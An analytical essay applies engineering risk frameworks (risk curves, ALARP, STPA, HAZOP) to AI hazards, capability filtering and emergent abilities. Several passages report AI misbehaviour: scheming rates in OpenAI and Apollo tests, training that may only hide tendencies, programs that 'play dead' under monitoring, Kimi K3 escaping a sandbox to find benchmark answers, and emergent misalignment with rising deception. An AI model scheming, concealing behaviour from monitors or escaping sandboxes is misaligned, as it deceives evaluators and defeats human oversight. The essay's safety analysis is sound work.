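Even for a single kind of harm, an average doesn't distinguish a likely small accident from an unlikely disaster. Kaplan and Garrick object to the phrase "probability times consequence" for this reason and prefer "probability and consequence". They ask three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet ⟨s, p, x⟩ of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and they define the risk as the whole set of triplets.

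A chemical plant might have these scenarios:

| Scenario | Chance per year | People injured | Chance per year of at least this many injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 10% | 1 | 11.1% |
| Large leak | 1% | 20 | 1.1% |
| Explosion | 0.1% | 500 | 0.1% |

The average is 0.8 injuries a year. A second plant, with an 80% chance each year of injuring one person and no chance of anything worse, has the same average. The last column shows the difference. Kaplan and Garrick plot that column against the damage to draw a "risk curve", and they say that the curve is the risk, while the average is only its mean. They add that a full account needs a family of curves, because the probabilities are themselves uncertain.

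They also respond to critics of a large US study of nuclear reactor accidents, who had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They add a category called "other" and give it a probability. The evidence for estimating that probability always includes the fact that none of the scenarios in the category has happened yet.

This approach still uses the average, but as one measure among several. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, calculates expected damage from the set of scenarios, and Paté-Cornell (2025) describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes. An insurer covering frequent small losses may need only the average. But the average is a poor guide where rare disasters cause most of the harm, because a few years of records may contain none of them.

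The set of triplets, however, has the disadvantage of not separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as disaster researchers wanted to do. A figure of 500 injuries does not show whether the main problem is the chemical, the number of people nearby or their lack of protection. An analyst can find out by redrawing the curve for each proposed measure, such as moving the plant or changing the chemical. This takes more work than filling in three factors, but it also shows whether the measure prevents the small leaks or the explosion.

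### Dividing by the ability to cope

The longer version of the equation is:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a version of the formula that divides by the ability to cope to argue that existential risk is "limitlessly great". An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so nobody can recover from it. The ability to cope is therefore zero, and dividing by zero makes the risk limitless. They add that the ability to cope may also be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system.

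The definition of an existential catastrophe implies that it is permanent, but not that people are completely unable to cope with it. Coping includes limiting the damage during an event as well as recovering afterwards. A government that can shut down data centres while an AI system is getting out of control has some ability to cope, even if nobody could recover if the shutdown failed. Hendrycks and Mazeika could reply that they mean the ability to cope once the catastrophe is complete. But then they risk counting permanence twice, because it is already one of the main reasons for rating the severity of an existential catastrophe so highly.

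The division is harder to defend. Strictly, dividing by zero gives no answer at all, although the result does grow without limit as the ability to cope shrinks towards zero and the other factors stay the same. But there is no need to divide. An analyst could measure coping on a scale from 0 to 1 and write:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability × (1 − Coping)

With no ability to cope, the risk is now hazard times exposure times vulnerability, which may be very large but is finite if its factors are. In both formulas coping lowers risk, but only dividing by the ability to cope makes the risk infinite. If the multiplication sign is not meant literally, the division sign presumably is not either, so it cannot support a conclusion about how large the risk is.

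The argument also wrongly implies that every staircase poses a limitless risk to anyone who might die falling down it, since death is permanent for the person who dies.

An infinite risk would not help in making decisions either, because half of infinity is still infinity, so halving the chance of catastrophe would seem to achieve nothing. In the passage that follows, Hendrycks and Mazeika instead measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. They assume for simplicity that catastrophe strikes at a constant average rate. Each extra nine then makes permanent failure ten times less likely, and civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. If the chance is about 1 in 100 each year, the average wait is about 100 years, and at 1 in 1,000 it is about 1,000 years.

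These finite gains make a better case for safety research than the infinity does. Hendrycks and Mazeika also hold that no level of reliability makes an existential risk acceptable, because humanity cannot tolerate even one such failure. That claim does not depend on the division. Later successes cannot make up for a permanent catastrophe the way good years can make up for a company's bad one.

Safety engineers have the same problem with their two-factor formula. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". An ordinary assessment would then give every such release the same infinite risk, however unlikely the catastrophe. They suggest using a principle from British safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable".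 Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A measure that costs only slightly more than it is worth is therefore still required.

This principle does not fully solve the problem of infinite harm. If the harm were infinite, any reduction in its probability would be worth an infinite amount, and no cost could be disproportionate. The principle works only if people treat the harm as finite, at least when comparing measures. Its advantage is that it focuses on what the next safety measure would achieve, which is often easier to estimate than the total risk.

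Feakins and colleagues mention work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, a gain of at least one nine. Under the principle, the developer would next ask what another nine would take, and would record the reasons for stopping or going on. Feakins and colleagues want those affected, such as regulators, users and developers, to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. An existential risk also affects everyone who never used the model.

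## What counts as a hazard in a machine learning model

Hendrycks and Mazeika give alignment the job of reducing hazards inherent in a model. In a chemical plant, the hazard may be a tank of toxic liquid, but it is less obvious what the hazard is in a trained model, which is a file of numbers. There are at least four candidates: the trained model itself; a capability, such as being able to break into computers; a tendency, such as deceiving users whenever the truth would lower a score; or a state of the whole system, which includes the model's users, its safeguards and whatever it is connected to. The choice matters because a safety measure can remove a capability but leave a tendency untouched, or the reverse.

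### Two definitions

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which is broad enough to cover all four candidates. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines it more strictly, as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of private data or a failed mission. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method that looks for hazards in how a system is controlled as well as in broken parts.

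If toxic gas escapes from a plant, the escape is a hazard even if the wind carries the gas away from everybody, because the wind could have blown towards a town. The wind is not part of the hazard, because engineers can't control it. They also leave out any state that the system needs to be in to do its job. An aircraft in flight might crash, but STPA doesn't count "aircraft in flight" as a hazard, since preventing it would mean not building aircraft. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard. STPA treats faults in single components, such as a failed brake, as causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves.

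Under Guide 51, a full tank is already a hazard, while under STPA the hazard is the leak. But if the plant could do without the chemical, an STPA analyst could list "the plant stores this chemical" as a state to prevent.

### Three test cases

Three examples help show what counts as a hazard. A coding assistant has learned how to attack computers but refuses to do it. The cleaning program that earns its reward by wetting floors runs on a computer with no robot attached. A charity's model accurately predicts which pensioners are likely to fall for a telephone scam, so that volunteers can warn them, but a gang of fraudsters then gets a copy.

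| Candidate for the hazard | Coding assistant that refuses | Cleaning program with no robot | Scam model in the wrong hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A capability | Yes | No | Yes |
| A tendency | No, as long as it refuses | Yes | No |
| A state of the whole system | Only if attackers can get past the refusals | Only once somebody connects a robot | Yes, once the gang has it |

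If the trained model itself is the hazard, almost every useful model counts as one. Somebody could retrain the assistant until it stops refusing, or install the cleaning program in a robot, and either possibility is enough to make the model a "potential source of harm". This definition therefore cannot help a developer decide which models to worry about. It is more useful to a security team, because a thief who copies the model file gets everything in it.

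A search for hazards needs to cover both a model's capabilities and its tendencies. An analyst who checked only capabilities would miss the cleaning program, which has a bad goal but no ability to act on it. The scam model has no tendency to help or harm and gives the gang the same predictions it gave the charity, so an analyst who checked only for bad tendencies would pass it. People can also supply whatever is missing. A fraudster can use the scam model with bad intent, and an engineer can connect the cleaning program to a robot that gives it the means to flood a corridor.

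If a hazard is a state of the system, what counts as one depends on the setting. For the coding assistant, the worst-case conditions certainly include a determined attacker. If some wording would get the assistant to write a working attack, the system is in a hazardous state even if nobody has found that wording yet. For the scam model, the hazard in STPA is that its predictions are available to people who will misuse them. The model's accuracy is not itself a hazard, because the charity wanted it to be accurate.

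What counts as a hazard also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. The *STPA Handbook* recommends including the parts that designers have some control over. A company that runs the assistant on its own servers controls the refusals and the user accounts, but one that publishes an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify, gives up most of that control. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that such a company can no longer easily restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards. The last hazardous state it can prevent is the publication of a dangerously capable model, so for this company the capability and the system state are nearly the same thing.

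Evaluators also have to choose what to measure. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* describes tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators compared it with closed American models after switching off the safeguards that the public versions have, so they were comparing capabilities. On 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, the most capable comparison models ran code of their choosing in 20 on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 is nearly the opposite of the coding assistant that refuses, because its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it could not complete the browser tasks.

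STPA's definition is better for judging a particular deployment because it accounts for who can reach the model and what barriers they face. Guide 51's definition is more useful during training, when the developer may not know where the model will run, because it counts capabilities and tendencies as hazards before there is a system to analyse.

### Whether a small harm is enough

Goal misspecification means giving a model the wrong goal, as the cleaning program's designers did. Feakins and colleagues regard it as a well-established hazard, but note that some writers on AI safety restrict their analysis to catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues, for example, set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask who decides when a wrong goal becomes a hazardous event under such a restriction, and whether it does so only when the damage passes that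 threshold, when deaths are reasonably foreseeable, or when the model is superintelligent and scheming.

A threshold of this kind works badly as part of the definition. Suppose each flooding robot does $20,000 of damage a year and the threshold is a billion dollars. The wrong reward would become a hazard when the company sold its 50,000th robot, even though the program had not changed. By then the mistake would also be much more expensive to correct. Under Guide 51, the reward is a hazard from the start, and the number of robots affects only the size of the risk.

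Clymer and colleagues need to limit their task, and a high threshold is a reasonable way to choose which hazards to analyse first. But readers may take "outside the analysis" to mean "safe". Feakins and colleagues mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could cause psychological harm well below any catastrophic threshold.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if it is severe enough in human terms. A hospital whose model misses a tumour has a safety problem, but a streaming service that compresses a few seconds of video too much does not. Without such a limit, every wrong prediction would be a safety failure. But the limit applies to outcomes, so a wrong goal that could lead to a serious outcome counts as a hazard whether or not the outcome has occurred.

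In STPA, managers, regulators or customers list the losses they want to prevent, and can rank them, before anybody looks for hazards. An STPA analyst would say that the hazard is water on a floor where people walk, and that the wrong reward is one of its causes. The wrong reward would not count as a hazard at any scale, because it is a fault in one component.

### Removing a hazard and containing it

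Hendrycks and Mazeika took their slogan about leaks from a 1978 article by Trevor Kletz, who wanted chemical engineers to try to do without a dangerous substance before adding equipment to control it. This approach is called inherently safer design. Engineers can replace the substance with a milder one, keep less of it on site, use it at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant so that operators have fewer chances to make mistakes. "Safer" is more accurate than "safe" because a substitute can have its own hazards. Refrigerator makers replaced toxic gases such as ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much less dangerous in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer.

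Valves, alarms and thick walls contain the hazard in a full tank without removing it, so the tank can still leak if they all fail at once. Emptying the tank removes the hazard because there is then nothing to leak.

Varshney uses the example of an airship. Filling it with something other than hydrogen excludes the hazard, while equipment that keeps the hydrogen from igniting only controls it. He takes four strategies from general safety engineering and finds a counterpart for each in machine learning:

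| Strategy | Example from engineering | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can understand, using only inputs that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its intended load | A limit on how badly the model does in the worst plausible conditions |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to predict when unsure and passes the case to a person |
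| Procedural safeguards | Audits and posted warnings | Software that warns inexperienced users, and code and data open to inspection |

The safety reserve has an exact form. Let θ stand for whatever the designer doesn't know about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h in those conditions, and R*(θ) for the risk of the best model that somebody could have built knowing θ. The designer then looks for a model that keeps this ratio small:

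Worst-case ratio = max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

Suppose a diagnostic model might be used at either of two hospitals. A model built for the first would make errors on 2% of patients there, and a model built for the second would make errors on 4%. Dividing a candidate's error rate at each hospital by the rate of the model built for that hospital gives two ratios. A candidate with error rates of 3% and 12% has ratios of 1.5 and 3, so its worst-case ratio is 3. A candidate with error rates of 4% and 6% has ratios of 2 and 1.5, so its worst-case ratio is 2. The second candidate is safer by this measure, even though it has a higher error rate at the first hospital.

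In Varshney's version of inherently safe design, the hazard is that a model will learn some quirk of its training data that does not hold elsewhere. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not assign this hazard to alignment. A model might predict pneumonia partly from the make of the X-ray machine, because the sickest patients in its data came from one hospital. If the model is simple enough to read, an engineer can see the term for the machine and delete it. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that explaining a complex model after training does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

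Being able to read the model only reveals the hazard. Removing the hazard requires deleting the term, which may also reduce accuracy somewhat on data resembling the training set. In the 2021 scheme, this work would fit more naturally under robustness, which includes coping with unfamiliar conditions, or under monitoring, which includes inspecting models. It would not help with the scam model either, since fraudsters could use a readable version just as well. Nobody can read a language model with trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) the way an engineer reads a short formula.

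### What alignment training does

Developers usually train a language model on a large amount of text and then train it further to behave well, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. If the hazard is the model's knowledge of how to attack computers, this further training limits the hazard by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. The model still has the knowledge, and anyone who gets past the refusals can use it.

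Feakins and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They assume that developers cannot remove all of it because there is so much training text. Developers therefore reward acceptable answers. To catch some of the harmful answers that still get through, they then add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it responds. Each layer lowers the risk, but the knowledge stays in the model.

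If the hazard is a tendency, the same kind of training acts on the hazard itself. Scheming is a clear example because the danger lies in the model's inclination to scheme. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming to under 1%. This weakened the hazard without removing it, much as diluting a chemical does. At a rate of 0.5%, a model that carried out a million tasks like those in the tests would scheme in 5,000 of them. Feakins and colleagues class the result as risk reduction rather than elimination.

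A lower rate in tests could mean that the tendency has weakened or that the model has become better at hiding it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* similarly warns that training may only hide a capability or remove part of it. The paper also describes simple self-copying programs, called digital organisms, that evolved to "play dead" whenever a monitor was checking them and behaved differently afterwards.

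In arguing for alignment, Hendrycks treats it like the switch to a milder chemical. The comparison is partly right, because alignment training resembles inherently safer design in changing the model instead of putting a barrier around it. But a trained tendency may not survive an unusual request or further training by somebody else, whereas a dilute acid stays dilute whoever handles it. Alignment training can therefore fail in much the same way as a barrier, when somebody finds a way past it.

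### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers follow Kletz's advice more closely when they keep dangerous knowledge out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers filtered out text with both peaceful and harmful uses, which took less than 1% of the total training computation. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of this retraining, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after the main training.

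After filtering, the models could still use harmful information that a user put into the prompt, just as a plant with an empty tank can still process chemicals that somebody delivers. The researchers found that circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful, could complement the filtering.

Moonshot filtered the training data of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne, the company removed cyber-related material both from the text and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. It then tested how often the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

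| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, so they did not eliminate the hazard. Moonshot had the more modest aim of not releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts helped meet that aim on this test, because the version without them beat DeepSeek's open model and the released version did not, but an attacker could still download DeepSeek's model.

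Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology. Finding a flaw in code takes much the same skill whether the programmer plans to repair it or exploit it, so a model that keeps its coding ability probably keeps much of its hacking ability too. The two results are not directly comparable, because *Deep Ignorance* measured how well the filtering survived retraining, while Moonshot's score describes the model as released, before any such retraining.

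The filtering also makes the model less useful for defence. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention, and a model that is worse at finding flaws helps less with this. In STPA's terms, some of what Moonshot removed was closer to "aircraft in flight", a condition the system needs to do its job, than to a leak, which should be prevented.

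Filtering also doesn't change a model's tendencies. Constantin recalls that in August 2026 Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. A successor with less knowledge of hacking might be worse at escaping but just as likely to try.

### Where the 2021 agenda puts this work

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* treats the removal of dangerous capabilities as part of monitoring, although filtering is close to what Kletz recommended and might seem to belong to alignment, the pillar that reduces inherent hazards. The paper calls for researchers to scan models for dangerous capabilities, and then either prevent a model from acquiring them or teach it to forget them. This grouping is practical, because a developer has to find a capability before removing it. But it does not match the risk equation, where monitoring lowers exposure,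 because a model that has forgotten how to attack computers is less of a hazard to everyone it can reach. Alignment in the narrower sense covers only what a model is disposed to do, so the removal of capabilities has no obvious place among the pillars.

The agenda's appendix is also inconsistent about alignment. In the wet-floor footnote, alignment reduces the hazard itself. A table on the next page sets the twelve research problems against five hazards, and its caption defines a tick as meaning that the problem reduces "vulnerability or exposure to a given hazard". All five alignment problems have at least one tick, which would mean that alignment reduces vulnerability or exposure instead.

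The caption may be careless, in which case adding "or the hazard itself" would fix it. Another possible explanation is that several of the table's five hazards (known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, long tails, and adversaries and deception) can reach a model from outside, and a model with a better objective may withstand them better. Work on proxy gaming, for instance, has a tick for adversaries and deception. In the boat race, improving the score makes it less vulnerable if the hazard is a program that searches for loopholes in the score, but reduces the hazard itself if the hazard is the boat that rams other boats.

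## Finding hazards that appear only as models grow

The 2021 agenda's phrase for monitoring, "identifying hazards", covers two activities. Hazard identification means working out in advance what could cause harm, while hazard detection means noticing during operation that a hazard is present. For example, an engineer identifies a hazard by writing "chlorine could escape from this joint" before a plant opens, and an alarm detects it when chlorine escapes.

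*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses the phrase "identifying hazards" in the heading of its discussion of anomaly detectors, but these detect hazards, by warning operators when a running system encounters something unusual. The paper covers identification under "hidden functionality", where researchers inspect a model for abilities that its designers did not know about. Detection often depends on identification. For example, a plant rarely has a chlorine alarm unless somebody has listed chlorine as a hazard.

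### How engineers list hazards in advance

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the parts of a system. Engineers ask how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and which controls are already in place. For a relief valve, they might record that corrosion could make the valve stick shut, that pressure would then build until the tank burst, and that the existing control is a yearly inspection.

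A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what each part of a design is meant to do. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team of experts divides the design into nodes, each with its own function. They then combine a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "part of", with an attribute of the node. For a pipe that carries coolant, "no" and "flow" give "no flow". The team asks what could cause this, whether it would be dangerous and how to prevent it, then repeats the questions for "less flow" and "more flow". This routine makes experts consider cases they might otherwise skip.

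HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design's intent, so the team has to know that intent. FMEA needs a list of parts that fail in known ways. Both also draw on past accidents. For example, engineers know to list corrosion as a risk for a valve because other valves have corroded.

### A guide word applied to an underwater vehicle

Qi and colleagues adapted HAZOP to systems that contain machine learning and called the result HILLS. Their test case was an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer itself in. A neural network locates objects in the vehicle's camera images, and the vehicle uses those locations to plan its path.

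One node is the flow of data from the camera to the network. Combining "no" with "action" gives a vehicle that does nothing while the current pushes it around. The team recorded this hazard as "erratic trajectory", because the vehicle could move into an unsafe area. One cause is a camera that briefly sends no data. The remedies include a second guidance system that uses sound, a route planned in advance, and a rule that the vehicle keeps as far away as it safely can when it is uncertain.

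That entry would look much the same for a vehicle without machine learning. HILLS therefore adds two levels of analysis, one for how people built the network and one for its internal layers. Some guide words needed new meanings. "Less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, now means too little data. Others are new, such as "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered. Applying "wrong" to the labelling of training images points to mislabelled images, which lower the network's accuracy and could make the vehicle misread an obstacle.

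The results get vaguer inside the network. When a layer extracts the wrong features, the analysis lists "wrong outputs" and suggests checking the training settings, but doesn't show what the vehicle would do. The team would have to trace the error back up through the levels, and Qi and colleagues leave much of that to future work. The team can still find many hazards with HILLS because everybody agrees on what the vehicle is for, which makes deviations recognisable.

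A language model has no such single purpose. Suppose a team applies the guide word "more" to a coding assistant and gets "more ability than intended". This is a valid deviation, but the guide word doesn't help the team work out which ability it might be. They will probably think of hacking, because other people have already worried about it, but they would miss an ability that nobody has thought of.

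Ziosi and colleagues describe some attempts to help such a team find hazards. The team can examine a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and look for ways each could lead to harm. It can also start from a harm and work backwards to possible causes. Existing catalogues of AI risks also help the team overlook fewer hazards, though Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that a long catalogue can look more complete than it is.

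### Emergence as a hazard

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defines an emergent hazard as one that arises as a system gets larger or as people combine its parts, and that does not exist in smaller versions of the system or in the parts themselves. Engineers could therefore examine every part and every earlier version without finding such a hazard.

The paper gives three examples of unexpected capabilities. Larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could do arithmetic although nobody had specifically trained them to. In some small networks, performance on new examples rose from chance to perfect long after the error on the training examples had levelled off. After the release of a model that works with images and text, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to their requests produced much better pictures.

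Only the arithmetic clearly fits the definition. The small networks changed with more training, not with size. The image model did not change at all, since it could already make the better pictures and people had not found the right words. That was a failure of identification that a more thorough search could have prevented. But a search of the smaller GPT-3 models for arithmetic would have found little, at least with the usual tests.

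### Whether the jumps are real

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and larger models have. Nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance typically stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then climbs well above it. For example, GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion.

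A model's failure on a test can mislead researchers about what larger models will be able to do. In a test called Word in Context, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. A safety team that had accepted the GPT-3 developers' explanation would have ruled out the ability too early.

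Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of L tokens, such as the digits of a sum, and gets credit only if all of them are right. If the tokens are independent, then:

Chance of a correct answer = p^L, where p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

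Here p is the chance of getting one token right, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants, with α negative. As N grows, p rises smoothly, but p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent and use the formula as an approximation. With made-up constants, a ten-digit answer would give these results:

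| Parameters | Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and seem to lack the ability completely. Counting wrong digits instead shows steady progress as models grow.

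Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. When they counted wrong digits in GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps disappeared, and with enough extra test questions even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option highest.

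For a safety team, though, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one. If an attack on a computer takes ten steps and fails when any step fails, an attacker gains little from a model that gets eight of them right. The danger rises as steeply as the last column of the table, even though each step improves smoothly. The other columns are useful as a warning, because a developer who measured each step separately could estimate when the whole attack would start to work, as long as somebody had already thought of that attack and divided it into steps.

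### Where the dispute stands

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the point about metrics, noting that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there are no partly correct answers to ignore. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that a smooth metric can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues preferred metrics such as the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

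Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups also appeared with a continuous metric, so the scoring had not created them.

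A similar split appeared in a language model with half a billion parameters. After resetting its final layers, researchers retrained it 80 times on the same mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some runs scored close to zero because the model had not learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large learned the format reliably.

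Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so they see one draw from this distribution. If 5% of runs at some size acquire a dangerous skill, a single run will probably look safe, but the next run of the same size could still acquire it. Zhao and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on the largest models because training one many times would cost too much, so the size of this effect at the frontier is unknown.

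In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was too noisy to interpret or showed no trend. Results on the same task could also differ between experiments. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, although both groups had trained on some of the same data.

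Other evidence suggests that performance can change predictably as models grow. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation under controlled conditions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that even models with 4 million parameters follow a predictable law for pretraining loss, the error in predicting text. However, they needed to try 256 combinations of training settings at each model size to estimate the law accurately, and 16 were too few for a reliable estimate. They think better metrics reduce the irregularity on specific tasks but do not remove it.

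The choice of metric produced many of the jumps, but not all of them, and a jump at one size does not prove that smaller models lacked the skill. Forecasters can predict a model's overall error fairly well, but nobody knows in advance whether a particular dangerous ability will behave like the 18 tasks or the other 28.

### Emergent misalignment

The researchers in this dispute had a test for each ability. Emergent misalignment is harder to anticipate because the harmful behaviour has little to do with what developers are training the model to do. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their experiment. They took several well-behaved language models and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they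 also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that was presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant wrote the flawed code as well as on the flaws themselves. An analyst who checked the training data in advance would have listed "the model may write insecure code" as the hazard and would have had little reason to test how the model answers questions about other subjects.

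This fits the part of the 2021 definition about combining parts, because neither the original model nor the file of code showed the broader behaviour. It is less clear whether that behaviour also depends on model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open-weight models and thirteen sets of training data. The two studies differ in their models and in how they measure misalignment.

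Much of the difficulty lies in measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. Of the behaviours studied, deception rose most consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the training responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

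Developers who know about this hazard can test for it at intervals during fine-tuning instead of only at the end. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. But a model that passes these tests may still be misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three remedies that reduced the misbehaviour but left some that appeared only in response to particular prompts, including harmless ones.

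### Tests, thresholds and forecasts

Without a complete list of hazards, developers rely mostly on capability tests. The 2021 agenda called for scans that would also look for abilities nobody had yet observed. It suggested testing the scanners by planting a hidden function in a model and checking whether they find it. This measures how well a scanner finds the kinds of flaws researchers know how to plant, but a good score is weaker evidence that it would find other kinds.

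Test results can also understate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will. Small changes to a prompt's wording can change the score too. Even an accurate score measures what the model can do, not the risk it poses.

Companies turn the scores into decisions by setting thresholds. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, such as in helping to make biological weapons, the company must add safeguards or delay the release. Feakins and colleagues compare these thresholds to the safety integrity levels that engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. Engineers set an integrity level after assessing how much the equipment must reduce the risk, usually under industry standards. AI companies choose their own thresholds under voluntary commitments.

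A threshold also depends on somebody having already identified the hazard, such as a model helping to make biological weapons. Testing then shows whether a model poses that hazard, which is useful when an ability appears suddenly, but it doesn't identify hazards that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks concentrate on capabilities and undesirable tendencies, and cover how people will deploy a model less systematically.

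A company can also act on a forecast. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Acting on an expectation leaves more time to prepare, but outsiders will find an expectation harder to check than a test score. Forecasting also works best for changes that build up gradually, because forecasters have no trend to extend before a sudden jump.

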